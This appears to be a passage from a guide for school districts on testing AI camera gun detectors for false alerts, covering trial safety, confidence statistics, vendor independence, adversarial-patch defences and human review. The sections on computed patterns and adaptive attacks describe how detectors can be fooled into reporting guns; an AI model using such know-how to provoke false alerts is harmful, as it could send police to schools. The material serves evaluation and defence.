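For each alert, the log should record the camera, the time, the object, the last stage it reached and who stopped it. The district also needs to know how many cameras were running the software each day so that it can calculate an alert rate. It can't use a baseline from elsewhere. No federal agency tracks the use of AI detection systems in schools, according to Education Week (2026), and *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a theoretical paper on false alerts, had to use substitute data because operators usually keep theirs confidential.

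### What Escondido measured in 2022

A district has to stage attempts to cause false alerts if it wants to learn what happens when somebody tries, because ordinary logs show only what happens by accident. Escondido Union School District in California staged a test of Omnilert in 2022 and put the results online in *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022*. Starting at six in the morning, officers displayed a rifle and handguns in front of cameras at the district's Felicita site and its main office.

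| Camera | Detections | What the district noted |
|---|---|---|
| Felicita car park, first camera | 0 | An officer held up a handgun well within the advertised range |
| Felicita car park, second camera | 2 | Both came after the low light had passed, though an officer walked around with a rifle for a long time |
| Felicita lobby | At least 2 | None came as officers entered by the public door, which is far from the camera |
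| District office entrance | 3 | The camera was an older model, and alerts came slowly |
| District office lobby | 7 | The district expected many more |
| Gate intercom with a low-resolution camera | At least 1 | The district planned to install this unit at every site's main gate |

The district did several things well. It used its own cameras in their real positions, compared the alerts with the raw footage, and estimated the pixels per foot where it thought distance might explain a miss. It also published results unflattering to a product it was evaluating. One camera produced no detections, and the analyst asked whether the box that camera draws around moving objects had interfered with the software. A vendor testing on its own clean footage might never have had reason to ask this.

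But the write-up doesn't include how many times officers walked past each camera, so "7 detections" can't be converted into a detection rate. It could mean seven out of eight or seven out of 70. More importantly for false alerts, the test involved only real weapons. Nobody carried a phone, a toy or a picture of a gun, and nobody measured what a human reviewer did with the alerts. Testing for missed guns is worthwhile, but a district that tested nothing else would have every reason to ask for a lower threshold and no way to see how that affected false alerts.

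### Keeping the police out of the trial

A false alert trial needs stricter precautions than its harmless objects suggest, because its purpose is to make the system report a gun.

The people in front of the cameras should be adult volunteers, not students. They should consent in writing after learning that the vendor's staff may watch the footage and how long it will be kept. The test should take place when the school is empty, in practice on a holiday, with someone at each entrance to turn visitors away. Neighbours also need a warning, because a passer-by who sees someone carrying a toy gun across a car park may call 911, and that call will reach the police no matter how well the district has isolated its software.

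The district should give the police department, the 911 centre and the school resource officer the date and hours of the test and a telephone number for the person in charge. Having an officer on site with a radio is better still. Everyone should also agree beforehand how to report a real emergency during the test, so that a dispatcher doesn't dismiss it as part of the test.

Then the district and the vendor have to disconnect the live alert path. Alerts may go out by text message, through an app and to 911 software, and they may also lock doors or sound alarms. Someone should list all of these outputs and switch them off for the cameras in the trial. At Kenwood, the police came because a single recipient had missed a cancellation. Before the trial, the vendor should send a dummy alert, and the district should confirm that nobody outside the trial receives it. After the trial, they should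 reconnect everything and send another dummy alert to check that it reaches everybody, because otherwise the school could reopen with a gun detector that can't alert anyone.

A safer method is to film the trial on the school's cameras with the gun detection software switched off, then play the recordings through a separate copy of the software. The live system never receives the images, and the vendor can run the same clips at several thresholds. The recordings must have the same compression and frame rate as the live video, or the results won't apply to the live system. The dummy alert can test whether notifications reach the right people, which replay can't do.

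Human reviewers are harder to test fairly, because they will look more carefully if they know it is a trial. The district can use a practice queue that mixes trial clips with recordings of real past alerts, without telling reviewers which are which. Pressing the confirm button in this queue should not trigger anything. The district shouldn't put test clips in the live queue, since a reviewer who expects tests might dismiss a real gun as a test.

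### What to carry past the cameras

If a person holding a printed picture of a gun sets off an alert, the cause may be the picture, the way the person is holding it, or a dark coat against a pale wall. The trial needs controls to separate these explanations. *Metal / Weapons Detection Test Procedures*, from the security-product testing publication IPVM, describes a similar control for walk-through scanners. A "sterile" employee, meaning one with no metal on them, carries weapons and harmless items through the scanner. A set of controls for cameras might look like this.

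| What the volunteer carries | What an alert would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Posture, clothing or the background is enough |
| A blank sheet of paper | Holding something flat is enough |
| A sheet with a random coloured pattern | Any busy print is enough |
| A sheet with a plain picture of a gun | The software accepts a flat picture as a gun |
| A phone, an umbrella or a musical instrument | The system confuses guns with things students bring every day |
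| An obvious toy or stage prop | The system flags look-alikes, so the reviewers have to stop them |
| A police training gun, carried by an officer | The system is working |

The last row checks that detection is working. If the training gun causes no alert, the lack of alerts for everything else is uninformative, because the camera may not be running the software at all. An Omnilert executive told Undark that the site of the Antioch shooting had cameras, but that the gun was not in view of any camera running gun detection. Realistic replicas should stay out of the trial unless police officers carry them.

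Testers should carry each item past the camera at several distances and angles and in different light. Warner reports that Athena's system detected guns in every position the company tried except one, in which a person 30 feet away pointed the weapon straight at the camera. False alerts may depend on angle just as much, so a test from one spot could miss them. Three distances, two angles and two light levels make 12 combinations. Five passes in each come to 60 passes per item, or 360 for the six harmless items in the table, which would take six hours at one minute per pass.

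Volunteers should carry the blank sheets and the pictures in a shuffled order. If they carry all the blank sheets in the morning and all the pictures at dusk, nobody can tell the effect of the picture from the effect of the light. Several people in different clothes should take turns with each item. Testers should record distance in pixels per foot so that the results make sense for a camera with a different lens.

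For every pass, the log should record each stage the image reaches: the detector's score, whether the alert rule fired, what the vendor's reviewer decided and how long it took, what the district's reviewer decided, and who would have received a notification. An example from the vendor Ambient.ai shows why a single pass-or-fail column is not enough. *Why Our Platform Flagged a Toy Blaster* (Ashok, 2026) describes how the company's software raised a high-severity alert over children in costume with toy blasters before a person gave the all clear. Ashok, who works in marketing at the company, presents this as the system working as intended. A district's trial log would need two entries for it, a failure at the detector and a success at review.

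### Leaving computed patterns to the vendor

Districts should not try to make adversarial patches for their own gun detectors. They don't have the model, so they would have to design the patch on a different one and hope it also fooled theirs. A patch that worked might also work at every other school with the same software. Omnilert alone is in more than 600 schools across 50 districts, according to Undark. If a photograph of the patch were posted on social media, people could use it to trigger false alerts at any of those schools before the company had a fix.

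The vendor is in a much better position because it can run white-box tests, and adaptive tests in which the attacker also knows about the defences. It can do this in a laboratory with no connection to a live site, film the prints with ordinary security cameras and lock them away afterwards. These tests give the attacker every advantage, so if the vendor's own engineers make a serious effort and can't get a printed pattern through the alert rule, an outsider with less information will probably struggle too. If the engineers succeed, the vendor has found something to fix, though a student couldn't necessarily do the same.

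The district doesn't need to see the patterns, but it needs more than the vendor's word that it has done "adversarial testing". A useful summary would include the number of patterns tried, the size of the prints, the distances, the share of passes that raised an alert, and the threshold. If the vendor tested at a stricter threshold than the school uses, the result will look better than it should. An outside expert should check the work under a confidentiality agreement, if the contract allows it.

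The district can still test how people respond to an odd-looking print without having one that triggers the software. Reviewers see only clips the software has flagged, so someone can mark a clip of a volunteer holding the random pattern as flagged and put it in the practice queue. If reviewers confirm it as a gun, human review may not stop a false alert caused by a print.

### How much a clean result proves

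If volunteers carry a toy past the cameras 60 times without triggering an alert, the true alert rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. If the rate is p and the passes are independent, the chance of no alerts in n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit on the alert rate at 95 percent confidence. Three divided by the number of passes approximates this limit well.

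| Independent passes without an alert | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The 60 passes have to be separate attempts. If the software takes two frames a second, a volunteer who walks past for ten seconds appears in 20 frames, so three walks produce 60. But frames from one walk are nearly identical, so they aren't independent. If the three walks count as only three trials, seeing no alerts is still consistent with a true alert rate of up to 63 percent.

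Statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames per walk and r measures how alike the results within a walk are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 frames per walk and an r of 0.8, an invented but plausible value, 60 frames carry about as much information as four independent ones.

Errors from the same camera can also be related. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), several false alarms came from fixed hillside cameras, where the detectors marked a small spot near the horizon. In a school, the equivalent might be a coat hook or a fire extinguisher at the end of a corridor. A tester who makes sixty passes in front of one camera learns much less about the other 9,499 than about that one, so it is better to spread the passes over many cameras.

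The same caution applies to long periods without an alert. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) describes software that detects when someone covers a camera. The software raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of footage, but the paper reports that the true rate could still be as high as 0.33 an hour, or 7.9 per camera per day. Showing that a gun detector raises fewer than one false alert per 1,000 camera-days would take about 3,000 camera-days without an alert. A school with 12 cameras would need 250 days, while a district with 9,500 could collect that much footage in about eight hours, though it would cover only one day's light and crowds.

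A district can also have no serious false alerts simply because it has received too few alerts for one to be likely. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, a security official in a district neighbouring Baltimore County said the same system had produced no false positives there as severe as Kenwood's. He credited the district's practice of sending alerts to trained security staff instead of principals. He may well be right, but if such an incident happened once in every 3,000 alerts, a district that had received 500 would have an 85 percent chance of seeing none, regardless of who received them.

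The baseline helps to interpret any alert that occurs during the trial. In the Bosch pilot, the cameras made one false call in every 350 passes. At that rate, there is about a 16 percent chance of at least one false call in 60 passes even if the item being tested has no effect. A single alert is therefore weak evidence that the item has an effect, but two or more would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time.

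The district should also report the results for each item separately. The two detectors in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* met an overall target of detecting 95 percent of images with fire or smoke, but they detected only 91 to 92 percent of those with smoke alone. They met the target because they detected a higher share of the easier images. In a school trial, an overall false-alert rate that included hundreds of passes with blank paper could hide the fact that one toy set off the system half the time.

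### From one attempt to twenty

As a hypothetical example, suppose the detector fires in 30 percent of attempts with a particular kind of object, and reviewers wrongly pass 5 percent of the resulting alerts. Each attempt then has a 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5 percent chance of leading to a police call. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.985²⁰, or 26 percent. A district that looks only at the rate per attempt will therefore underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

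It can also overestimate one, because the 26 percent assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that 1.5 percent of objects fool the whole chain every time and the rest never do. Someone would then need to try 20 different objects to have a 26 percent chance of success, because trying the same object 20 times would leave the chance at 1.5 percent. At these rates, 20 attempts would also produce about six alerts for the reviewers, and by the third clip of the same student with the same cardboard shape, someone would presumably talk to him.

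The reviewers' 5 percent error rate is much harder to measure than the detector's 30 percent alert rate. If the detector fires in 30 percent of 60 passes, reviewers see only 18 clips, and at a 5 percent error rate they would wrongly approve about one. If they judge 20 clips and wrongly approve one, their measured error rate is 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 25 percent. Even if the detector's rate is exactly 30 percent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds could then be anywhere from under 1 percent to 79 percent.

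A district that reports a figure this uncertain to its board should include the range. The district can narrow the range by using the practice queue to show reviewers hundreds of clips without waiting for the detector to flag them. Those clips should resemble the ones the detector does flag, because reviewers will reject a blank sheet of paper much more easily than a convincing toy.

### Who could check a vendor's results

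As of December 2026, no public record shows that an independent body has tried to cause false alerts on a commercial camera-based gun detector. There is little independent testing of any kind, and the magazine Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapons detection works, in schools or elsewhere. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who has studied the limits of visual weapons detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world.

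A new international standard, IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), sets out how to test and grade software that analyses live video. The contents list in the edition from the Slovenian standards body SIST (2026) includes loitering, intrusion, abandoned objects and object classification, with levels of difficulty for conditions such as night, vibration and partly hidden objects. It has no heading for weapons or deliberate deception. A test laboratory could still use the method, especially "ground truth", a record of what was in each scene, made separately from the software's output.

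The National Safe Skies Alliance tests security equipment at American airports. Its *Report List 2021–2026* (2026) includes worker-screening systems from Evolv and Athena and video software from Ambient.ai for access control, but lists no test of camera-based gun detection. IPVM has experience with both cameras and scanners, and its use of harmless items comes closest to what a false alert trial needs. But testers also need access to the product. Evolv, which makes walk-through scanners, refused to sell IPVM one for independent accuracy testing, according to Stanley's *Are Gun Detectors the Answer to Mass Shootings?* (American Civil Liberties Union, 2022).

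A report from an outside body isn't necessarily independent either. In March 2022, NCS4, a centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, published a test of Evolv's scanner with an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv called NCS4 a "fully independent third party". IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, based on more than 1,000 pages of documents, reports that Evolv had paid for the test, drafted the scoring criteria and sent back at least 14 versions of the report. The published version left out the finding that the scanner had detected only 53 percent of knives.

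Evolv denied asking for changes to the scores and argued that publishing details of weaknesses would make people less safe. That argument has some merit, and it applies to adversarial patches too, but a vendor can keep a pattern secret and still publish how often it worked. NCS4 said that Evolv had only given feedback and had not edited the report directly. Its director also said that such reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities". Before relying on a report, a district should check whether it carries a similar disclaimer and ask who paid for the test, who chose the items and the pass mark, and whether the vendor could remove a result.

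## Software defences and what they cost in missed guns

A vendor whose detector is too easy to trigger can raise the detection threshold, but the software then misses more real guns. The defences below are meant to reduce false alerts without causing more misses like the one at Antioch.

Most research on defences, like that on attacks, concerns patches that hide objects from a detector, and these defences may not work against a pattern that triggers a false gun alert. None of the experiments described here attacked a gun detector.

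### Waiting for several frames

Vendors already use confirmation over several frames. Suppose a rule needs at least four detections in five frames. If a pattern triggers the detector in a share p of frames, and the frames are independent, its chance of meeting the rule is

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The first term covers four detections and one miss, which can fall in any of five positions, and the second covers five detections.

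The same formula applies to real guns. In *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance*, Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues (2020) tested a detector that found 84 percent of the handguns in still images from videos of shooting practice, but 34 percent in images of varied surveillance scenes. The shooting-practice images came from the same collection of 12 videos as some of the training images, so the lower figure is probably a better estimate of how the detector would perform on an unfamiliar camera. The table compares these handguns with Eykholt and colleagues' false stop signs.

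| What the camera films | Detected in a single frame | Passes four of five | Passes three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| False stop signs, weakest video | 25% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| False stop signs, strongest video | 79% | 72% | 49% |
| Handgun, varied surveillance scenes | 34% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Handgun, shooting practice | 84% | 81% | 59% |

A pattern that works in 79 percent of frames triggers an alert far more often than a gun that the detector finds in 34 percent. Requiring detections in four of five frames is still better than requiring three in a row, because it blocks the weakest pattern equally well and misses fewer clearly visible guns.

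These figures are only illustrations, because frames aren't independent. If all five always succeeded or failed together, the rule would have no effect and the weakest pattern would pass 25 percent of the time. At two frames a second, a minute contains 24 separate groups of five frames, which gives the weakest pattern at least a 31 percent chance of passing once and the poorly visible handgun at least a 68 percent chance. But a sticker can stay on a wall all day, so it can get many more chances than a gunman, who may cross the view in a few seconds.

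The best evidence that confirmation works comes from fire alarms. Dumitru and Spînu ran their system's fire and smoke detector on 49 video clips. When one flagged frame was enough to trigger an alarm, the system gave false alarms on 13 of 25 harmless clips. With confirmation, plus filters for size, colour and score, it gave a false alarm on only one, and it still caught 23 of the 24 clips that showed fire or smoke. With so few harmless clips, the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as 20 percent. The researchers made no such comparison for weapons, and nobody tried to fool the system. It took 3.2 seconds to report a weapon in a test clip, a delay the researchers attribute to confirmation.

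How the software links detections across frames also matters. Dumitru and Spînu's system treats two detections as the same object if their boxes overlap. If software using this rule examined two frames a second, someone walking across the view at 4.5 feet a second would move more than two feet between frames, so the boxes around a 7.5-inch handgun wouldn't overlap. The rule would reject the moving gun but confirm a poster on a wall, because the poster's boxes would overlap perfectly. Their system ran at about ten frames a second, where the problem is much smaller. A vendor with a slower system can instead follow the person and check for a gun near the same hand in each frame.

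### Hands, poses and surroundings

Software can also check whether the object is in someone's hand. A method by Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues locates 25 points on each person's body, such as the elbows and wrists, and uses them to draw boxes around the hands. A classifier then examines only those boxes. In a second version, the classifier also receives a stick-figure drawing of the person's pose, because people firing a handgun tend to stand in recognisable ways.

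Adding the person's pose helped the software find more guns, raising recall from 74 to 84 percent on the shooting-practice images and from 20 to 34 percent on the surveillance scenes. The published precision and recall imply that false positives also rose, from 6 to 22 on the first set and from 2 to 11 on the second. In one example, an object in a person's right hand and the person's posture together produced a false detection. Examining only the hands removes errors elsewhere in the image, but adding the pose makes the software more likely to report a barely visible gun.

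A print held in the hand passes the location check. If it shows a good picture of a gun, the classifier will probably accept it, and holding it out at arm's length makes the pose count towards an alert as well. The clarinet at Lawton Chiles was held like a shouldered rifle, so its pose would presumably have counted in the same way. The hand rule also misses a gun on a table or in a holster, and any gun held by someone whose arms the software can't locate. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues did not test deliberate deception, and they left phones, keys and wallets for later work.

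*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) presents a broader check called SCEME, which tests whether an object fits its surroundings. For each region where the detector might find an object, SCEME records the region's appearance and its relation to the other regions and the whole scene. Each kind of object has its own autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild data, and does this well only for data like its training examples. If the detector reports a boat on a dining table, the "boat" autoencoder rebuilds the record badly, and the large error marks the detection as suspicious.

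SCEME is the only defence described here that researchers tested against appearing attacks. They scored it by the chance that it would rate a tampered region as more suspicious than a clean one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. For false objects created with sticker-like patterns, it scored 0.97 and 0.99 on two collections of everyday photographs, but the researchers pasted the stickers into the image files and didn't print them. A defence can also score high on this measure and still catch only a modest share of attacks. In a separate test on altered stop signs that the detector had mislabelled, SCEME caught 54 percent at a setting that wrongly flagged one clean region in 1,000, and 74 percent at one in 100.

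This approach is difficult to apply to guns. Neither photograph collection has a gun category, and a real gun in a school corridor is far out of context. A check trained on ordinary school footage could flag a gunman's weapon as readily as a patch, and software that discarded flagged detections might then discard real guns. SCEME also did better when a false object overlapped a real one, but real guns nearly always overlap the person holding them, so overlap would be of little use in telling real guns from false ones.

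### Attacks designed around the defence

The researchers tested SCEME against patterns computed to fool only the detector. An attacker who knew about the context check could search for a pattern that fooled both. Defences that do well against existing patterns often fail against such adaptive attacks.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), a different team despite the names, added ten published defences to the same detector in *PBCAT*, then tried to hide people from it using full knowledge of how each defence worked. Without a defence, a patch cut the detector's average precision from 96.2 to 37.3. The best defence, Jedi, which masks areas with unusually complex detail, raised it to 64.4. Two others made it lower than with no defence, at 24.1 and 19.3. Against clothing covered in adversarial patterns, average precision was no higher than 6 with any of the ten.

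Such failures can occur when a defence relies on a feature that patches don't need, such as harsh contrast. The attacker penalises that feature when searching for a pattern and gets one that is perhaps a little weaker but that the defence misses.

Other defences only obstruct the attacker's search for a pattern that works. For example, a step that cuts out part of the image can break the pixel-by-pixel calculation that the attacker's program uses to improve a pattern. The search then fails and the defence looks strong, even though patterns that would beat it still exist. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) got round such steps in several defences by treating them, during that calculation only, as if they left the image unchanged.

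A credible evaluation therefore gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence, tries several kinds of adaptive attack and reports the worst result. It should also show that the attack works. If a pattern covering half the image still fails, the attack is probably faulty. For a gun detector, the evaluation has to include appearing attacks, tested at the threshold and alert rule that customers use. It should also report how many real guns the defended detector finds at the sizes common on customers' cameras.

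In PBCAT, Li and colleagues argue that testing on image files is sufficient, because printing and filming a pattern only weaken it. That is reasonable for measuring how well a defence resists attack, but a vendor still has to film real guns to find out how many more the detector misses with the defence in place.

### Finding a patch and blurring it

Zhang and colleagues' own defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), uses wavelet decomposition to search at several scales for areas where brightness changes strongly. At the finest scale, it measures the changes within blocks of two by two pixels, averages the result over neighbouring blocks and blurs any area where the average exceeds 0.17, with black as 0 and white as 1. A lone vertical edge where brightness jumps by 0.4 averages about 0.13, so ASD leaves it alone, but it blurs a busy pattern with such a jump in every block because the average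 stays at 0.4.

ASD would not help against an ordinary photograph of a gun, and it could blur a real gun. A dark pistol against a pale wall might produce a jump of 0.7, which averages about 0.23 and exceeds the limit. Zhang and colleagues also warn that at coarser scales the outline of a small object can resemble an adversarial pattern, so that ASD blurs out the whole object, which is a serious concern for a handgun 10 or 16 pixels long.

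To compensate, ASD runs the detector on the original image and three blurred versions, then merges all the detections. This works for finding a hidden person, because one detection in four is enough. It fails against an appearing attack, because a false gun detected in the original image stays in the merged results. A vendor could instead require the gun to appear in every version, but the software would also reject any real gun that the blurring had erased.

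Zhang and colleagues tested their own defence properly, using three adaptive attacks, all aimed at hiding people. The most effective used a pattern with so little contrast that it stayed under ASD's limit, and it cut average precision to 58.8. Combining ASD with a detector trained to resist faint patterns raised the worst result to 88.0. Accuracy on unaltered photographs of people barely changed. On a general collection of everyday objects, measured on a stricter scale, it fell from 37.4 to 34.9, and they didn't measure it for guns.

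### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training puts the attack into the training process. In its general form, it looks for the model settings θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is the correct answer, δ is an alteration to the image, f is the detector with settings θ, L measures how wrong the detector's answer is, and E averages over the training images. The inner search finds the alteration that increases the current detector's error most, and the outer search adjusts θ to reduce that error.

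PBCAT combines two kinds of alteration. It places a patch at random on about half the objects, divides each patch into 64 pieces and keeps the half that affect the detector's error most. It also adds noise to the whole image, too faint for people to notice. Against the hiding patch that had cut the undefended detector's score to 37.3, the PBCAT version scored 77.6. Against the two kinds of adversarial clothing, it scored 60.2 and 56.4, while the undefended detector had scored almost nothing. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 96.2 to 95.4.

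Training on patches alone, without the faint noise and the selection of pieces, didn't work. The detector scored 35.4 against the patch and under 2 against the clothing. Li and colleagues didn't test appearing attacks. Resistance to one kind of attack doesn't automatically carry over to another, so a vendor that has trained its detector against hiding attacks shouldn't assume that it also resists appearing attacks.

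The small loss on unaltered images may not hold for guns either, because it was measured on photographs of people, who are much larger than handguns. According to *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), an earlier form of adversarial training, aimed at changes across the whole image, lowered average precision by about 26 points on a common test collection. The loss also depends on the detector's design. Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family, which many weapon detection projects use, because no suitably pre-trained version existed. When Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained a YOLO model, its usual image-processing network lost so much accuracy on unaltered images that they replaced it.

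To defend against false guns, a vendor would have to take images without guns, add patterns that raise the gun score, and train the detector to report no gun. If the search for these patterns is unrestricted, it will eventually produce an image of a gun, and the training will then penalise the detector for recognising it. PBCAT limits each colour change in its patches to about a quarter of the full range, and a similar limit would reduce this risk. The vendor would still need to check recall on real guns after every round of training.

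### Combining several models

Adversarial patterns that fool one detector don't reliably fool others, so requiring several models to agree before sending an alert should prevent many of the false alerts. It will also cause the system to miss some real guns. In this example, each of four independent models detects a real gun 80 percent of the time and mistakes a patch for a gun 20 percent of the time.

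| Rule | Gun passes | Patch passes |
|---|---|---|
| Any one model | 99.8% | 59% |
| At least three of four | 82% | 2.7% |
| All four | 41% | 0.2% |

The percentages are invented, and real models' errors aren't independent, because the models all receive the same dim or blurred image. A convincing toy gun would probably fool all four.

Jadhav, Karekar and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection*, combined four models to find more weapons and did not consider attacks. The best single model had a mean average precision of 0.814. Taking the highest score from any model raised this to 0.838, while various averaging methods lowered it to between 0.73 and 0.78. Some of that loss may come from including weaker models, since one of the four reached only 0.60 by itself.

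One of their examples shows how requiring models to agree can miss a weapon. Three models scored it at 0.81, 0.42 and 0.30, and the fourth gave it no score. With a threshold of 0.50, using the highest score would detect the weapon, but averaging over all four models (0.38) or requiring any two to agree would miss it. A vendor that advertises "multiple AI models" may therefore have made its system easier or harder to trigger, depending on how it combines them.

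### What a proof covers

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch of a given size can defeat it. Xiang and Mittal's DetectorGuard was the first certified defence against patches that hide objects from a detector. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that only estimates where objects are. Each feature in the second network depends on a square of 33 by 33 pixels, and the squares start eight pixels apart. A patch 32 pixels wide can therefore affect at most (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 features in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 in the image. DetectorGuard limits how much any small group of features can contribute to the second network's estimate. If the second network finds an object where the ordinary detector reports none, DetectorGuard raises an attack alarm.

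DetectorGuard's main proof covers a single square patch meant to hide an object, measuring 32 by 32 pixels in an image scaled to 416 by 416. If DetectorGuard can certify an object, it will either find at least part of it or raise an alarm. It could certify between 2 and 32 percent of objects, depending on the images, the detector and the patch's distance from the object.

DetectorGuard reduced ordinary accuracy by at most one percentage point, which Xiang and Mittal describe as negligible. But it also raised false attack alarms on 0.9 to 4 percent of unaltered images. If school footage resembled the test images, a 1 percent rate at two frames a second would mean a false alarm from every camera about every 50 seconds. Someone might also set off the attack alarm deliberately to cause trouble, so it should never lead to a police call by itself.

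For false detections, Xiang and Mittal suggest checking each box again with a robust image classifier and dropping any that it labels as background. They offer no proof for this extension. If a patch fills most of the box, they accept that the software may report it under a wrong label, because they argue that a patch has no correct one. In a gun detector, a patch labelled "gun" would cause the kind of false alert that the defence is supposed to prevent.

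Even if a detector could be proven to resist false guns, it would miss many real ones. Suppose someone proved that nothing inside a square of a certain size could make the detector report a gun in a particular scene. That would include the pixels of a real gun, so the detector would miss any gun that fitted inside the square. A 32-pixel square in a 416-pixel image corresponds to about 148 pixels in a 1,920-pixel camera frame. With the lens in the earlier example, a handgun 20 to 60 feet away spans only 10 to 30 pixels, so it would fit inside the square.

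This argument applies to a single image. Movement or a second camera can add information. A camera at right angles to the first would see a sheet of paper edge-on. Two cameras side by side could measure depth, though only coarsely. With the same lens and a foot between the cameras, a gun 20 feet away and a foot in front of someone's chest would shift about 2.3 pixels relative to the shirt between the two images. The pistol's thickness would account for only a quarter of a pixel. Depth might separate a picture on a T-shirt from a gun held out in front of it, but it wouldn't separate a cardboard cut-out from a pistol. These are calculations, not test results, and both arrangements need two cameras covering the same spot.

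### What a vendor should adopt first

| Defence | Attacks tested | Main result | Effect on finding real guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation over several frames | None | False fire alarms on 1 of 25 harmless clips instead of 13, with other filters | Adds a delay; can reject guns that the detector sees only intermittently |
| Body pose added to hand check | None | False positives rose from 6 to 22 | Recall rose from 74% to 84% |
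| Context check (SCEME) | Appearing and hiding, with stickers added digitally | Score of 0.97 to 0.99 for sticker-like false objects | Not measured; a gun in a school is itself out of context |
| Patch blurring (ASD) with adversarial training | Hiding only, adaptive | Average precision of 88.0 in the worst of three patch attacks | Not measured; may blur small guns |
| Adversarial training (PBCAT) | Hiding only, adaptive | Average precision of 77.6 under a patch, against 37.3 undefended | Not measured; small loss for people |
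| Combining four models | None | Mean average precision of 0.838 with the highest score, 0.73 to 0.78 with averages | Depends on the rule; agreement loses guns |
| Certified defence (DetectorGuard) | Proof for hiding only | Certifies 2% to 32% of objects | Not measured; a proof against false guns would exclude small real ones |

The first defence should be to require a detection in several frames before raising an alert, because this needs no retraining and removes brief false detections whatever their cause. The vendor should choose the rule by replaying footage of real guns, filmed on cameras like its customers', and counting how many guns each version of the rule causes the system to miss.

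Requiring the object to be near a hand is a sensible second step. It should prevent most false alerts from posters and wall stickers while causing few missed detections when someone has drawn a gun. A vendor that also promises to find unattended guns needs a separate rule for them. Using body pose is more doubtful, and the vendor should let it raise a gun's score only after measuring how many extra false alerts it causes among people holding phones and instruments.

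Retraining should come third, after the two rules, because it can lower recall without anyone noticing, whereas a vendor can adjust or switch off the rules in an afternoon. The training images should include the harmless objects that have already caused false alerts, and then gun-free scenes with computed patterns of limited strength. Retraining adds no delay once the software is running.

At first, a second model, a patch detector or a context check should only add a warning to the alert, not cancel it. All three can be wrong about real guns, and the losses would compound if they could cancel alerts. Four filters that each keep 95 percent of real guns would together keep only 81 percent if their errors were independent. Certified defences can wait until someone proves a useful limit on false detections, probably with the help of video or a second camera.

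## Human review and the decision to call the police

Human review should stop nearly any false alert caused by a computed patch. A patch exploits the way a model turns pixels into a score, and people don't recognise guns that way, so a reviewer who looks at a patch on a rucksack will see only a square of coloured blotches.

Human review is much less reliable when the object is a look-alike, such as a good toy pistol. It is also much less reliable when the picture is blurred, because enlarging the crop adds no detail.

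A false alert caused by a patch could still pass review if the reviewer sees no gun but trusts the software's score over their own eyes. A sensible rule is that reviewers confirm an alert only if they can point to the gun. If the only buttons are "confirm" and "reject", reviewers following this rule would reject some real guns in poor light, so the screen also needs a "can't tell" button that starts a quick further check.

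### What the reviewer needs to see

Unlike the enlarged crop of the object, the full frame shows the object's size against the person's body and what people nearby are doing. If six students are chatting beside someone who is supposedly holding a rifle, that is evidence, though not proof, that there is no rifle.

Video is even better. *Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a prototype that sends people 5- to 10-second clips of unusual events from security cameras and records their verdicts. For a gun alert, the clip should start before the detection, because it may show the person taking the object out of a lunch bag. A few seconds of footage from after the detection also help, but the reviewer has to wait for them.

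A second camera can show that an apparent gun is flat or is a shadow on the ground. The software should open the nearest other view automatically, since a reviewer in another state won't know which camera to choose. The reviewer also needs local information, such as the dates of plays and dress-up days and a list of objects that have triggered false alerts on each camera. This information would have helped with the clarinet flagged at Lawton Chiles.

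### How the alert affects the reviewer

Psychologists have studied similar decisions in cancer and baggage screening. None of the experiments below used gun alerts, and most participants were students, so the results are better evidence of which errors to expect from reviewers than of how often those errors will occur.

People tend to defer to computer warnings. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 people each check 300 mammograms for cancer, 30 of which contained one. A computer message suggested cancer on 20 of those 30 and, wrongly, on 90 of the 270 healthy images. People reported more cancers that weren't there when they saw the message. Changing the wording from "Cancer Present" to "Cancer Likely" made no detectable difference to these false alarms, so a vendor probably can't solve the problem by labelling its alerts "possible gun".

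Showing the machine's result only after reviewers have made a first judgement might help. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared a box that appeared with the mammogram to one that people could ask for after making a first judgement. When the box was optional, false alarms fell from 30 to 17 percent, but misses rose from 26 to 32 percent, and people asked for the box on only 34 percent of images. In a second experiment, everyone had to look first and then saw the box, which reduced misses without increasing false alarms.

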